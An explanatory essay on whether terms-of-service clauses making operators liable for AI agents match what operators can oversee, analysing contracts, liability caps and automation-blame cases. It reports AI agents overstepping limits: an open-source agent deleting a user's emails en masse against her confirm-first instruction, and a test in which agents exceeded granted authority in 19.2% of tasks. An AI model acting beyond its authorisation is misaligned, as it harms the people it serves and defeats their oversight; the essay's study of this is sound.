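# Whether disclaimers that make operators responsible for AI agents match what operators can oversee

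## What does it mean to be responsible for an AI agent?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take a series of actions towards a goal someone has given it. It may run commands on a computer, buy things or send messages, including emails that a chatbot would only draft for a person to send. Agents now do mundane work. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) described handing over his email inbox to them, and suspected that "my AI agent didn't flag this for me" would soon be a common excuse.

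Someone still has to answer for the missed message, or for something worse. Companies that supply agents, and websites on which agents act, commonly state in their terms of service that whoever runs an agent is responsible for what it does. Such a term is a disclaimer, which means the company denies responsibility for a loss or assigns it to the other side. The disclaimer establishes who is responsible on paper, but not who could have prevented the harm in practice or who ought to pay for it.

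### The people and companies involved

A self-employed translator tells an agent to tidy her inbox and book her a trip to a conference. She is the operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent to work and under whose account or authority it acts. The agent may come from one company and the AI model inside it from another; both companies are providers. Her mail service, the airline's website and her bank are platforms, because the agent acts on them and they did not supply it. A mail company that offers its own agent is a provider of that agent. Her inbox contains an unpublished novel that a publisher sent her to translate. If the agent leaks it, the novelist is a third party, someone who is harmed by an agent but has no contract with its operator or provider.

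"Operator" has other meanings elsewhere. In *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, it covers the provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer and distributor of an AI system. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that each category carries duties matched to its role and its control over the system. The Act's nearest word for the translator is "deployer", a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, but that definition excludes personal, non-professional use. She is therefore a deployer when the agent sorts her clients' mail but not when it books her family holiday. OpenAI also had a product called Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025 and folded into ChatGPT that July. For discussing disclaimers, the most useful meaning is the narrow one, the person or firm running the agent, at work or at home.

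### Causing, blame, duty and liability

"Responsible" also has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates causing an outcome from being properly held to account for it. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but she may not be to blame if she had no reason to expect it. People also use the word for an obligation, as when they call parents responsible for a child's safety before anything has gone wrong. A fourth meaning is legal liability, which means a court can order a person to pay.

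The translator's case shows how all four differ. Suppose a conference organiser asks the translator for "the document", meaning her passport details, and the agent replies with the novel. The translator had told the agent never to send an attachment without asking her, but an update from the agent provider had broken the feature that asks.

The agent's message caused the leak, and her decision to run the agent and the provider's decision to ship the update were earlier causes. She deserves little blame, and the provider deserves more if it skipped testing. She had a duty to prevent the leak all along because she had accepted the manuscript in confidence, and the provider had a duty to supply a product that people can control. Her contract with the publisher may make her liable for any leak, however it happened, while the provider's terms may prevent her from recovering the money. She would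 then pay the whole cost of someone else's mistake. The novelist is in a worse position than she is because he is not a party to either contract.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) adds answerability as a notion between duty and blame. It is an obligation to explain and justify what happened to those it affected. The translator owes the novelist an account even if she did nothing wrong. She might show that her conduct was not at fault, or admit a fault and offer an excuse, such as a gap in her instructions that she could not reasonably have noticed. She can be blamed only if neither reply succeeds.

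### How people oversee agents

The most direct form of oversight is to approve each action. Before acting, the agent sends the operator a request, called an approval prompt, which the operator allows or refuses. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists among the company's safeguards that the agent should ask before any significant step, such as submitting an order or sending an email. Egbon's *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks* (2026) similarly warns ordinary users against letting the assistant send mail without approval.

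*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) describes a test of four models on 286 tasks, each with a statement of what the agent had authority to do. Over 6,864 runs, agents exceeded that authority in 19.2% of the delegated tasks. Benign pressures in the situation led to more overstepping than malicious instructions that an attacker had planted, so an operator cannot blame the problem on attackers alone. The test gives some evidence that agents can stay within their authority by checking with the person in charge before completing a task.

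Having to approve each of an agent's actions can defeat the purpose of delegating to it. Baum and colleagues imagine a "secretary agent" that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. If the group head reviewed every item, she would be back to making individual decisions all day.

She could instead let the agent run, watch it, and interrupt when something looks wrong. OpenAI's product had a "watch mode" that required close supervision on sensitive sites such as email and banking, and the user could take over the browser at any point. This approach needs an attentive person and a working way to stop the agent.

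Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lacked the second in February 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, began deleting messages from her real inbox en masse. She had told it to confirm before acting. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it had managed a test inbox well for weeks and had gained her trust on small tasks. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, in a post quoted by Krebs on Security (2026). IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* recounts that she ran to the computer hosting the agent and killed every process on it. Her explanation, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), was that the agent had lost the instruction during context compaction, when agent software shortens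 the record of a long session to fit within what the model can process at once.

Watching can also mean reviewing a batch of actions afterwards, but some harms are visible only as a pattern. In one version of the secretary example, the agent has a reasonable ground for declining each meeting, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. Over a week, though, most of the refusals fall on students asking for supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. By the time their supervisor can see the pattern, the students have already missed the supervision they asked for.

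Advance limits are restrictions the operator sets before the agent starts, such as a spending cap, restricted access or a list of forbidden actions. The translator might give her agent a payment card with a low limit and no access to the folder of manuscripts. Baum and colleagues propose a fuller version, in which the operator writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it when the rules don't cover a situation, and when it must hand control back to a human. The operator then inspects the results and revises the document. Baum and colleagues present this as a complement to live intervention, since the conditions for handing back control determine when a person steps in.

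Operators don't set every advance limit themselves. OpenAI trained its Operator agent to decline banking transactions, even if the user wanted them. Some limits are also more reliable than others. Yue's "confirm before acting" was a sentence in the agent's instructions, and it disappeared along with other text. If the agent hadn't had permission to delete anything in her mail account, losing that sentence would have mattered much less.

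### From the conditions for blame to a yardstick

Philosophers usually hold that a person is blameworthy for an action only if she had control over it and knew what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him. On the usual view, to be blameworthy he would have to be aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, its likely consequences, and some alternative open to him.

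Philosophers disagree about how specific that awareness must be. Some hold that John must have foreseen the kind of injury that Mary suffered. Others think he only needed to expect that somebody might be hurt. Hardly any operators foresee that their agent will post a novel to a conference organiser, but most know that agents make mistakes. Nearly all operators therefore meet the knowledge condition for a surprising error on the looser view, and almost none do on the stricter one.

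Ignorance is not always an excuse. If John threw away the unread booklet that explained the button, most philosophers would trace the blame back to that earlier failure, though some would blame him only if he knew at the time that throwing it away was wrong. An operator who clicked past the permissions screen is in much the same position, provided the screen would have told her something useful.

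Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) connect these conditions to supervision in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if she has the causal power to make a difference to it, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own conduct (including her attention), and fitting intentions. The first three together are also sufficient for moral responsibility. So whether someone is to blame for failing to prevent a harm depends largely on the same facts as whether she could have prevented it. Sterz and colleagues do not count mere observers as effective overseers, or people with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Yue's messages from her phone look like pseudo-options.

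*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns the same ideas into practical questions: whether the information is available, whether the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly, whether she has the authority and skill to act, and whether she can intervene as often and as quickly as needed. The paper also distinguishes correcting a single output in real time from changing the system so that the fault does not recur.

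Together, these give five tests of how well an operator can oversee an agent in practice. Seeing and understanding come from the knowledge condition, and stopping and changing come from the control condition. The fifth test, volume, affects the other four, because a person who can properly check one action may be unable to check a thousand.

| Can the operator... | Yue and her inbox |
|---|---|
| see the action? | Yes, while it was happening. |
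| understand it? | Mostly. She could tell that she had not approved the deletions, but apparently did not know beforehand that the instruction had gone. |
| stop it in time? | Only in part. Orders from her phone failed, and the agent went on deleting until she reached the computer. |
| change the system? | In part. She could rewrite her instructions and cut the agent's permissions, but the compaction fault lay in the software. |
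| do all this at the agent's volume? | No. The deletions outran her commands. |

Yue is an expert in this very field and was paying attention, so most operators would probably have done no better.

Whether an operator can check all of an agent's work depends heavily on how much work the agent does. If the secretary agent handles 40 items an hour and its operator needs one minute to check each, checking takes 40 minutes of every hour. At a minute and a half per item, it takes the whole hour. If the agent also runs all night, it handles 960 items a day, which would take 16 hours to check at one minute each.

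Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a moral crumple zone. People seem to notice when they are in this position. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, describes an experiment that ended in a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

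### Paying without being at fault

An operator who fails these tests has a good defence against blame, but it may still be fair to make her pay. The law sometimes imposes strict liability, which Baum and colleagues explain as responsibility that follows from the act itself, with no need to show intention, recklessness or negligence. In many countries, a manufacturer is strictly liable for injuries from a defective product, however careful it was.

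One argument for treating operators in a similar way depends on what "opportunity" means. The translator had no chance to catch the message that leaked the novel, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions, when she decided whether to use an agent at all and which folders it could open. Baum and colleagues argue that this earlier chance is enough to make her answerable, even if her precautions were faultless. They treat whether she must also compensate the novelist as a separate question.

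Providers also have earlier chances to prevent harm, and often better ones. Baum and colleagues hold that the provider must answer for the harm when the operator set sensible limits and the software failed to keep to them. They add that the operator and provider can each be fully responsible for the same harm. The financial loss, however, has to be divided. If the leak costs €10,000, any amount that a disclaimer takes off the provider falls on the operator or stays with the novelist.

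Much therefore depends on why a disclaimer makes the operator responsible. If the reason is that she could have stopped the agent, the five tests apply directly, and a failed test undermines that reason. If the reason is that she chose to run the agent and benefited from it, her inability to stop it does not by itself excuse her. The question is then whether she or the provider was better placed to prevent the loss or insure against it.

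## What do the terms of service make operators responsible for?

The translator uses her agent under a contract she accepted when she opened her account. Some clauses in these contracts treat the agent's actions as the operator's own, and some require her to supervise it. Others disclaim any promise that the product works, limit what the provider would pay if it failed, or require the operator to pay when a third party sues the provider. Each clause applies independently of the others, so an operator who supervises her agent perfectly can still bear an entire loss.

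Three providers' contracts show the range of terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, apply to both consumers and businesses and override a customer's main agreement where the two conflict. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025 and were still the published version in July 2026. They govern the Free, Pro and Max plans for individuals. According to Anthropic's policy index, they also cover Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, when people use them through those plans. The consumer terms therefore apply to a self-employed translator on the Pro plan even when she uses it for work.

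The third contract is Docker's subscription agreement for businesses, which was last updated on 26 August (Docker, 2026). Docker sells an AI assistant called Gordon and "sandboxes", which companies use to contain agents by restricting the files and network addresses they can reach.

### Whose action was it?

Under section 14 of OpenAI's terms, the user decides what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and she is responsible for the actions it takes and the content it shares on her behalf. The section makes no exception for an agent that disobeys her. A user might argue that an email sent against her instructions was not sent "on her behalf", but the section doesn't settle this.

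Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for "allActions", which include manipulating software, processing data and interacting with other systems. The terms define Actions as steps taken on the user's behalf and based on her inputs, so here too she could argue that she isn't responsible for what the agent does when prompted by an attacker's hidden instruction in a web page. Another sentence in the terms weakens that argument by making her responsible for all activity under her account.

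Docker's terms assign responsibility much more explicitly. Customers acknowledge that every autonomous action is "initiated at Customer's direction and under Customer's control". They accept responsibility for these actions "as if Customer had performed them directly", whether or not anyone anticipated them, authorised them in advance or could have foreseen them. The definitions also make customers responsible in two ways. For AI features, "User" includes an AI agent, and the customer is responsible for its users' conduct. "Output" includes actions, all output counts as the customer's own data, and the customer is solely responsible for the legality of that data.

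The acknowledgement about control in Docker's clause is a statement of fact that the parties agree to treat as true. A customer may well have switched the agent on and chosen its settings, but that doesn't establish that the customer controls an action nobody could foresee. Signing the agreement doesn't give anyone a working way to stop the agent either. The clause assumes the control that blame requires and makes the customer's knowledge irrelevant.

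### Terms on the sites where agents act

A platform has a better case than a provider for holding the operator responsible when something goes wrong, because it didn't build the agent and often doesn't know what the operator told it to do. But one company can be both, as the social network X is when it supplies an agent that acts on its own site. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), a notice dated 9 September, summarises changes that took effect on 9 October. The terms make users responsible for their use of the service, including features that act autonomously for them. X presented the change as a clearer statement of users' existing responsibility. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to terms, still recorded the October version as current on 17 November.

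Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment while people watch, changed its terms more sharply. Its January 2026 terms made agents responsible for the content they posted and their human owners responsible for "monitoring and managing their agents' behavior". Making agents responsible had little practical meaning, since an agent has no money to compensate anyone.

Meta announced on 10 March that it had agreed to buy Moltbook (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026), and the site introduced new terms within days. AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, a summary of a report in The Verge, quotes the terms as making users "solely responsible" for their agents' actions, "whether they act autonomously or otherwise", so users' responsibility no longer depends on whether anyone intended the act.

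Under the old terms, owners already had a duty to monitor their agents. An owner who read her agent's posts every day and corrected it when it misbehaved could have said that she had done what those terms required. Under the new terms, she is responsible for the posts however closely she watched. DigitalToday described this as a move of responsibility from the AI to its human operator, which leaves out the earlier monitoring duty and so misses what changed for owners.

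JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use*, as they stood in September 2026, make anyone who deploys a visiting AI agent responsible for errors that result when the agent misinterprets instructions, does something unintended or "exceeds the authority you gave it". The agent must also identify itself as an agent at all times, label its traffic, answer truthfully if asked whether it is a human, and stay away if the bank tells it to.

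That last phrase makes the operator responsible even for the kind of overstepping seen in the test of four models. The clause also applies to a wide group of people, those who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of" an agent. The translator uses one, and its provider arguably enables its deployment. On that reading, the bank could hold either of them responsible, which providers' contracts with their customers try to prevent.

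JPMorgan Chase supplements its terms with a technical block. On 13 October 2026, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them, citing security risks (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). The terms had already reserved the bank's right to do so by technical means. The block prevents losses for which the terms would only assign responsibility afterwards. It also shows that a platform can have more practical control over an agent than the person running it, at least when the agent tries to log in.

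### What an operator must do to comply

Several of the contracts require operators to oversee their agents, mostly in general terms. Translating these requirements into tasks a person would have to do makes them easier to judge.

| Duty | What the operator would have to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: provide oversight appropriate to the task and its possible consequences | Estimate the harm each task could cause before delegating it. Watch the risky ones and check samples of the rest. |
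| OpenAI: set clear instructions and appropriate limits | State what the agent may not do, restrict its access and cap its spending, where the product allows this. |
| OpenAI: review actions and communications | Read the agent's messages and the record of what it did. |
| OpenAI: guide purchases, monitor accounts and raise errors promptly | Say what to buy and at what price, then check statements often enough to dispute a wrong charge. |
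| OpenAI: enable an outside app only after checking it | Know and trust the application, and read its terms and privacy policy. |
| Anthropic: confirm accuracy independently before relying on Actions | Check the result against something other than the agent's own account, such as the airline's booking page. |
| Anthropic: ensure that directed Actions break no law | Know which laws apply to each errand, including other people's privacy rights. |
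| Docker: configure the sandbox and its controls | List the folders and network addresses the agent may reach, and manage its passwords and keys. |
| Docker: verify all output before relying on it | Test the code and inspect the results of commands. |
| JPMorgan Chase: ensure that the agent identifies itself and labels its traffic | Choose an agent whose developer has built this in, and check that it works. |

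OpenAI's standard is usefully flexible, because an agent that sorts holiday photographs needs less checking than one that pays invoices. But "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The translator might decide that checking her agent's sent mail once a week is enough, and discover her mistake only after the novel has leaked. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by giving examples of tasks and the checks it expects for each, but section 14 contains none.

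The word "reviewing" also leaves open when the review should happen. An operator who checks an email before it is sent can prevent a leak, but by the next morning can only discover it. A later check may still be good enough for a misfiled message. The duty to monitor accounts also involves checking after the fact. By the time a wrong purchase appears on a statement, the money has usually gone, and the user can only report the error to her bank or payment company.

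Anthropic's advice to confirm results independently is sensible for a task with few results. If the agent booked a flight, a hotel and a conference place, the translator can look up the three reservations in a few minutes. But if it sorted 2,000 emails, checking where it put each one would take her about two hours and 47 minutes, at five seconds per email, and she would have done much of the work she gave to the agent. Checking a sample would be quicker, but Anthropic's terms advise against relying on "any" Actions without confirmation, with no exception for large tasks.

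Docker's configuration duties better match what a competent business can do. An administrator can decide in advance which folders an agent may open, and that limit will hold when nobody is watching. The duty to verify output is harder to meet. Docker defines output to include actions, so an agent may have deleted a database before there is any output to verify. The customer can then decline to rely on the result, but that won't restore the database.

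JPMorgan Chase requires everyone who uses or enables an agent to ensure that it complies with the bank's labelling rule. A typical consumer can't change how her agent's software presents itself to a website and may have no way to find out, though the agent's developer can do both. The consumer in effect has a duty to choose a product that complies, and she would need reliable information from the provider to do so.

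Some terms prohibit certain tasks altogether. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid users to rely on Actions to buy or sell securities, so a user who lets her agent trade shares breaks the contract even if the agent makes no mistake. Docker bars customers from using its services as the basis for systems involving "mission-critical business operations", as well as more obvious dangers such as nuclear facilities and air traffic control. These bans set limits in advance, but they prevent harm only if the operator knows about them and obeys them, or if the provider builds them into the product.

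Meeting all these duties would not transfer responsibility back to the provider. In OpenAI's section 14, the sentence that makes a user responsible for her agent's actions has no exception for a user who provided appropriate oversight. Her supervision may prevent a loss or help her defend herself if an outsider accuses her of carelessness, but under the contract the agent's actions are still hers. A user who neglects her duties is worse off because she has also broken a promise to the company.

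### No promise that the controls work

Anthropic's consumer terms disclaim all warranties (promises about the quality of what is sold), including those of reliability, security and fitness for a purpose, as far as the law permits. Under the terms, Anthropic provides Claude's Actions "as is", and users use them at their own risk. The terms also warn that Actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended".

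Software companies have used such language for decades, but it has a different effect when the same contract relies on a person to supervise the product. The translator's broken approval prompt is an example. Anthropic's terms let it update its software automatically without advance notice and modify its services at any time. If her agent had been Claude, the contract would have made her responsible for the agent's action, even though Anthropic could change the approval prompt and did not promise that it would still work afterward.

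Docker's agreement has the same gap. The customer must configure the sandbox, but Docker does not warrant that the service will be secure or free from error, and it will not pay for losses from "failure of security mechanisms". If a company correctly forbids its agent to open the payroll folder and a fault in the sandbox lets the agent in anyway, the company is still responsible under the contract for what the agent does there.

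OpenAI offers experimental features, which it calls beta services, on similar terms. It gives no warranty that a user's content will be secure or that the service won't lose or damage it, and it excludes these features from any indemnity it otherwise owes the customer. New agent features often appear in beta, so people may have less protection while they are still learning what can go wrong.

### A $20,000 loss on a $20 plan

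Suppose a consumer who has paid Anthropic $20 a month for more than six months asks her agent to reserve a hotel room for a conference. The agent reserves 40 non-refundable rooms at $500 each and charges her card $20,000. Assume the contract is enforceable as written, although courts may refuse to apply some of these clauses and Anthropic acknowledges in its terms that some jurisdictions restrict them.

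The Anthropic terms deal with her claim in two stages. The first excludes the company's liability for any damages, direct or indirect, arising from the service or its Actions, including liability for negligence and for losses that Anthropic could have foreseen. If the exclusion holds, she receives no damages from Anthropic.

The second stage is a cap, which matters if a court rejects the exclusion but upholds the limit on the amount. Anthropic's total liability to her cannot exceed the greater of $100 and what she paid for the service in the six months before the loss arose:

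cap = max($100, 6 × $20) = max($100, $120) = $120

She could recover at most $120 from Anthropic, or 0.6% of the loss, and only if she showed that the company was legally at fault or otherwise liable. She would bear the remaining $19,880 unless the hotel or her card company helped.

The cap depends on the subscription price, not on what the agent can access. It is $100 for a user on the free plan, and also for someone who joined two months ago and has paid $40. For someone who has paid $200 a month for six months, it is $1,200. To raise it to $20,000, a user would have to pay about $3,333 a month over the same period. The cap is the same whether the agent holds a prepaid card with $200 on it or the details of the user's main credit card.

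The prepaid card would have protected this user far more than the contract, because it would have reduced her loss from $20,000 to $200 without any dispute over liability. The cap also applies to all her losses and claims combined, so she could not recover a second $120 for a second mishap.

These figures come from the contract with Anthropic, PBC, the American company. A separate version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for contracts with Anthropic Ireland, took effect on the same day.

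Docker's general liability cap is higher for paying customers, at twelve months' fees for the service concerned. A business that had paid $3,000 over the year could in principle recover up to $3,000 for some failures. But Docker denies all liability for an agent's autonomous action "notwithstanding anything to the contrary" in the agreement, so the business would probably recover nothing for that. The free version of Gordon counts as a trial service, with a cap of $100 or the fees paid, whichever is greater.

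Small sums also discourage people from suing, since hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $120. Many users with the same complaint could share the cost of one case, but some terms prevent this. X has its users waive the right to bring or join class actions, to the extent the law permits.

### When somebody else sues

The cap limits what the provider owes the operator. It doesn't bind the novelist whose manuscript leaked, because he never agreed to it, so he might sue the provider directly. The indemnity in Anthropic's consumer terms addresses that risk by requiring the user to cover the company's losses from claims related to her use of the service or its Actions, including reasonable lawyers' fees.

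Suppose the translator's agent had been Claude, and the novelist sued Anthropic and won $20,000 after the company spent $30,000 on its defence. Under the wording of the indemnity, Anthropic could ask the translator for $50,000. The clause doesn't cap what she owes, and it has no exception for claims that result from the company's own mistakes, such as the update that broke her approval prompt. On a $20 plan, she could recover at most $120 from Anthropic.

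She might not control the defence either. Anthropic reserves the right to take over a case at the user's expense, and she must cooperate. It is unclear whether Anthropic would ever pursue an individual subscriber this way, since a translator may not have $50,000 and a company that sued its customers over its own product's errors would lose customers. The clause still gives Anthropic a strong position in a negotiation.

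Docker's indemnity is more specific about agents. The customer must defend Docker against third-party claims over any "action, Output, omission, or decision" by an agent operating for that customer. The clause expressly includes what agents do inside a sandbox supplied by Docker. In the payroll folder example, an employee whose salary became public could sue Docker over the faulty sandbox, and the employer would have to pay under this clause, though unlike Anthropic's user, it would control the litigation.

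JPMorgan Chase instead requires indemnity from those who use its systems to reach data about other people's accounts. The clause does not apply to the translator when she looks at her own account. It could apply to a company that collected her account data through an agent, depending on whether the company, or only the translator, counts as the person using the bank's website. The costs that JPMorgan Chase lists for a data breach include investigations, notices to customers and credit monitoring. For a large breach, these could far exceed what an individual could pay, so the bank is more likely to recover money from an intermediary.

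### The liability that providers keep

Providers accept some risks. OpenAI agrees to indemnify Enterprise customers and developers who use its API if a third party claims that the output infringes intellectual property. This protection does not apply if the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

Docker similarly defends customers against claims that its services infringe a US patent or copyright, but this defense doesn't cover anything an agent generates or does, even without an instruction from the customer. Docker also accepts responsibility for complying with AI laws that apply to its features in general, rather than to a particular customer's use. It promises to take reasonable security measures and to give notice of a confirmed security breach without undue delay.

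None of these promises would help with 40 hotel rooms or a leaked novel, but OpenAI's copyright indemnity is a useful model because it divides a risk according to what each side did. The provider pays if the customer used the safety features and had no reason to suspect a problem, and the customer pays if it ignored those features. A clause for agents could work the same way, with the provider covering unauthorised purchases when the operator had set a spending limit and the software exceeded it. A company would need good records of settings and actions to run such a scheme, but it would reward operators for the oversight that OpenAI's section 14 calls for.

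### Why companies write them this way

The companies give several reasons for holding operators responsible, mostly in the terms themselves. OpenAI and Docker emphasise that the operator selects the task, grants the access and writes the instructions. This is a good reason to hold her responsible for a reckless choice, such as giving an untested agent access to all her savings. It is a weaker reason when she set sensible limits and the software ignored them, because although she still chose to run the agent, there was nothing she should have done differently.

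Anthropic tells its users that AI models are "still improving in accuracy, reliability and safety". The warning is fair, and a user who has read it can't claim to have expected perfection. But it does less to justify making the user bear the loss when the model fails, because Anthropic has tested the model and can study its failures across many accounts, while a new subscriber has seen none of them.

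Anthropic's other reason is commercial. It calls the limits on its liability "essential" and says it would not offer the service on these terms without them. This argument has some force. If one in every thousand subscribers to a $20 monthly plan lost $20,000 each month, compensating them in full would take all the revenue from that plan.

If the rate were one in a million, full compensation would cost two cents per subscriber per month. The price argument therefore depends on how often agents cause large losses and how many of those losses a provider would have to cover. Anthropic can estimate both better than its subscribers can. Its terms give no estimate of either, so a user can't tell whether the $120 limit keeps a $20 service affordable or saves the company a few cents per subscriber.

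## Why do people get blamed for automated systems they barely control?

Docker's customers agree in a contract clause that every action an agent takes is under their control. Long before companies wrote such clauses, newspapers, investigators and courts were drawing similar conclusions about plant operators, pilots and drivers. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator can protect an automated system's reputation in a similar way, by taking the blame for an accident. This happens because the nearest person is still held responsible after control has passed to the system.

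Elish, an anthropologist, thinks people can end up with the blame without anyone planning it, through the way engineers divide work between people and machines and the way journalists report failures. She studies public blame, mainly in the United States, and doesn't address theories of legal liability. But she expects public blame to influence official reports and courts, and she warns that people who believe an accident was their own fault may not use their legal rights. A subscriber who blames herself for her agent's mistake is unlikely to ask whether the disclaimer is valid.

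### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were clearing a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor system. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started, as designed, but their water couldn't get through because workers had left a valve closed after a routine test two days before. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, so cooling water drained away.

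No indicator showed the control room operators that the valve was closed. They had no direct reading of the cooling water level in the steam generator and had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. With alarms sounding, they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps. More than sixteen hours passed without adequate cooling, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

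Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant and called for better control room design, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. In a television documentary twenty years later, a journalist said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

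He was probably right about the pumps. By the five tests of practical oversight, the operators could intervene, and they did when they overrode an automatic safety system, but they could neither see nor understand what was happening inside the reactor. The plant's managers had better opportunities. They chose not to shut the reactor down although the clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners to save money.

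### Air France 447

In an Airbus, the pilot's control stick sends commands to a computer, which moves the aircraft's control surfaces. In normal conditions the computer overrides any command that would make the plane stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. If important sensors fail, the computer removes that protection and leaves the pilots in charge.

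On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on a flight over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the two junior pilots at the controls pulled his stick back, which raised the nose. A synthetic voice announced a stall, which pilots correct by lowering the nose, but he kept pulling. The angle at which the wings met the air should have been about 3 degrees, but it rose to 23 and eventually to 41.

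Elish describes two features of the aircraft that made recovery harder. At 41 degrees the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The sticks also gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing, and at one point one pilot was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the ocean four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

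French investigators listed the causes as the frozen sensors, the crew's responses, the training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, and mentioned further down that Airbus had already begun replacing these sensors on other planes. Elish points out that American aviation rules also put the emphasis on the pilot. One rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over it. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

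The French courts have since moved away from blaming the pilots. In 2023, a lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France because it found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026, the Paris appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

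*Les fautes retenues* (2026), from the Cour d'appel de Paris, lists the faults of Airbus and Air France in the 2009 Paris-Rio crash. They read like failures to give people what they need to oversee a machine. Airbus had not provided a cockpit message explaining the origin of the fault in its first seconds. It had also not introduced a suitable stall recovery procedure before the accident, had underestimated the seriousness of the sensor fault, and had been slow to inform airlines. Air France had not trained its crews for this failure and had made too little use of their reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court rejected the defence's argument that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash. The presiding judge, quoted in AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which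 the pilots' actions occurred".

The case may not be over. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) announced an appeal to France's highest court and pointed out that prosecutors had argued against convicting the company at the first trial, and Air France also said it would appeal. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reported that the fines equaled a few minutes of either company's revenue, but the head of the victims' association said the ruling, which came 17 years after the crash, had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots.

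Delay may partly explain who gets blamed. Elish's own counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. When a technician typed commands quickly, the machine could deliver a dose while indicating that it hadn't, so the technician would deliver another. The press blamed the computer, but by then nearly two years had passed since the first overdose, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

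The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' complaints of pain. People blamed the plant operators and pilots, who had seen alarms and done the wrong thing, but not the technicians, who had seen nothing. Someone who sees part of a failing system can therefore be blamed more than someone who sees none of it. Many agents keep a detailed record of their actions. An operator who could have read that record, but had no realistic chance of understanding it in time, is in a position more like the pilots' than the technicians'.

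### Why it is hard to supervise a machine that usually works

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which Elish draws on. Designers automate a job because they think people are slow and unreliable. They leave people the parts they couldn't automate, usually watching for failures and taking over when one occurs. These are among the hardest parts, and automation removes the daily practice that would prepare people for them.

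People who monitor a system that usually works become less attentive, which is called automation complacency. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one email out of every 500, and its operator reviews 100 emails a day. She will see a serious mistake about once every five working days. If the provider makes such mistakes ten times rarer, she will see one about every ten weeks, and the longer gap will make the next mistake easier to miss.

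Operators also lose skill when automation does their work. Two of the three Air France pilots had spent most of their careers in aircraft that largely flew themselves, and Elish reports a suggestion that this loss of practice was a main reason they couldn't recover from the stall. A translator whose agent has sorted her mail for a year may no longer know which clients are sensitive about deadlines, so she is less able to notice when the agent offends one.

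People also trust machines too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It affects experts as well as beginners. Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* cites research in which doctors followed a machine's recommendation over their own judgement.

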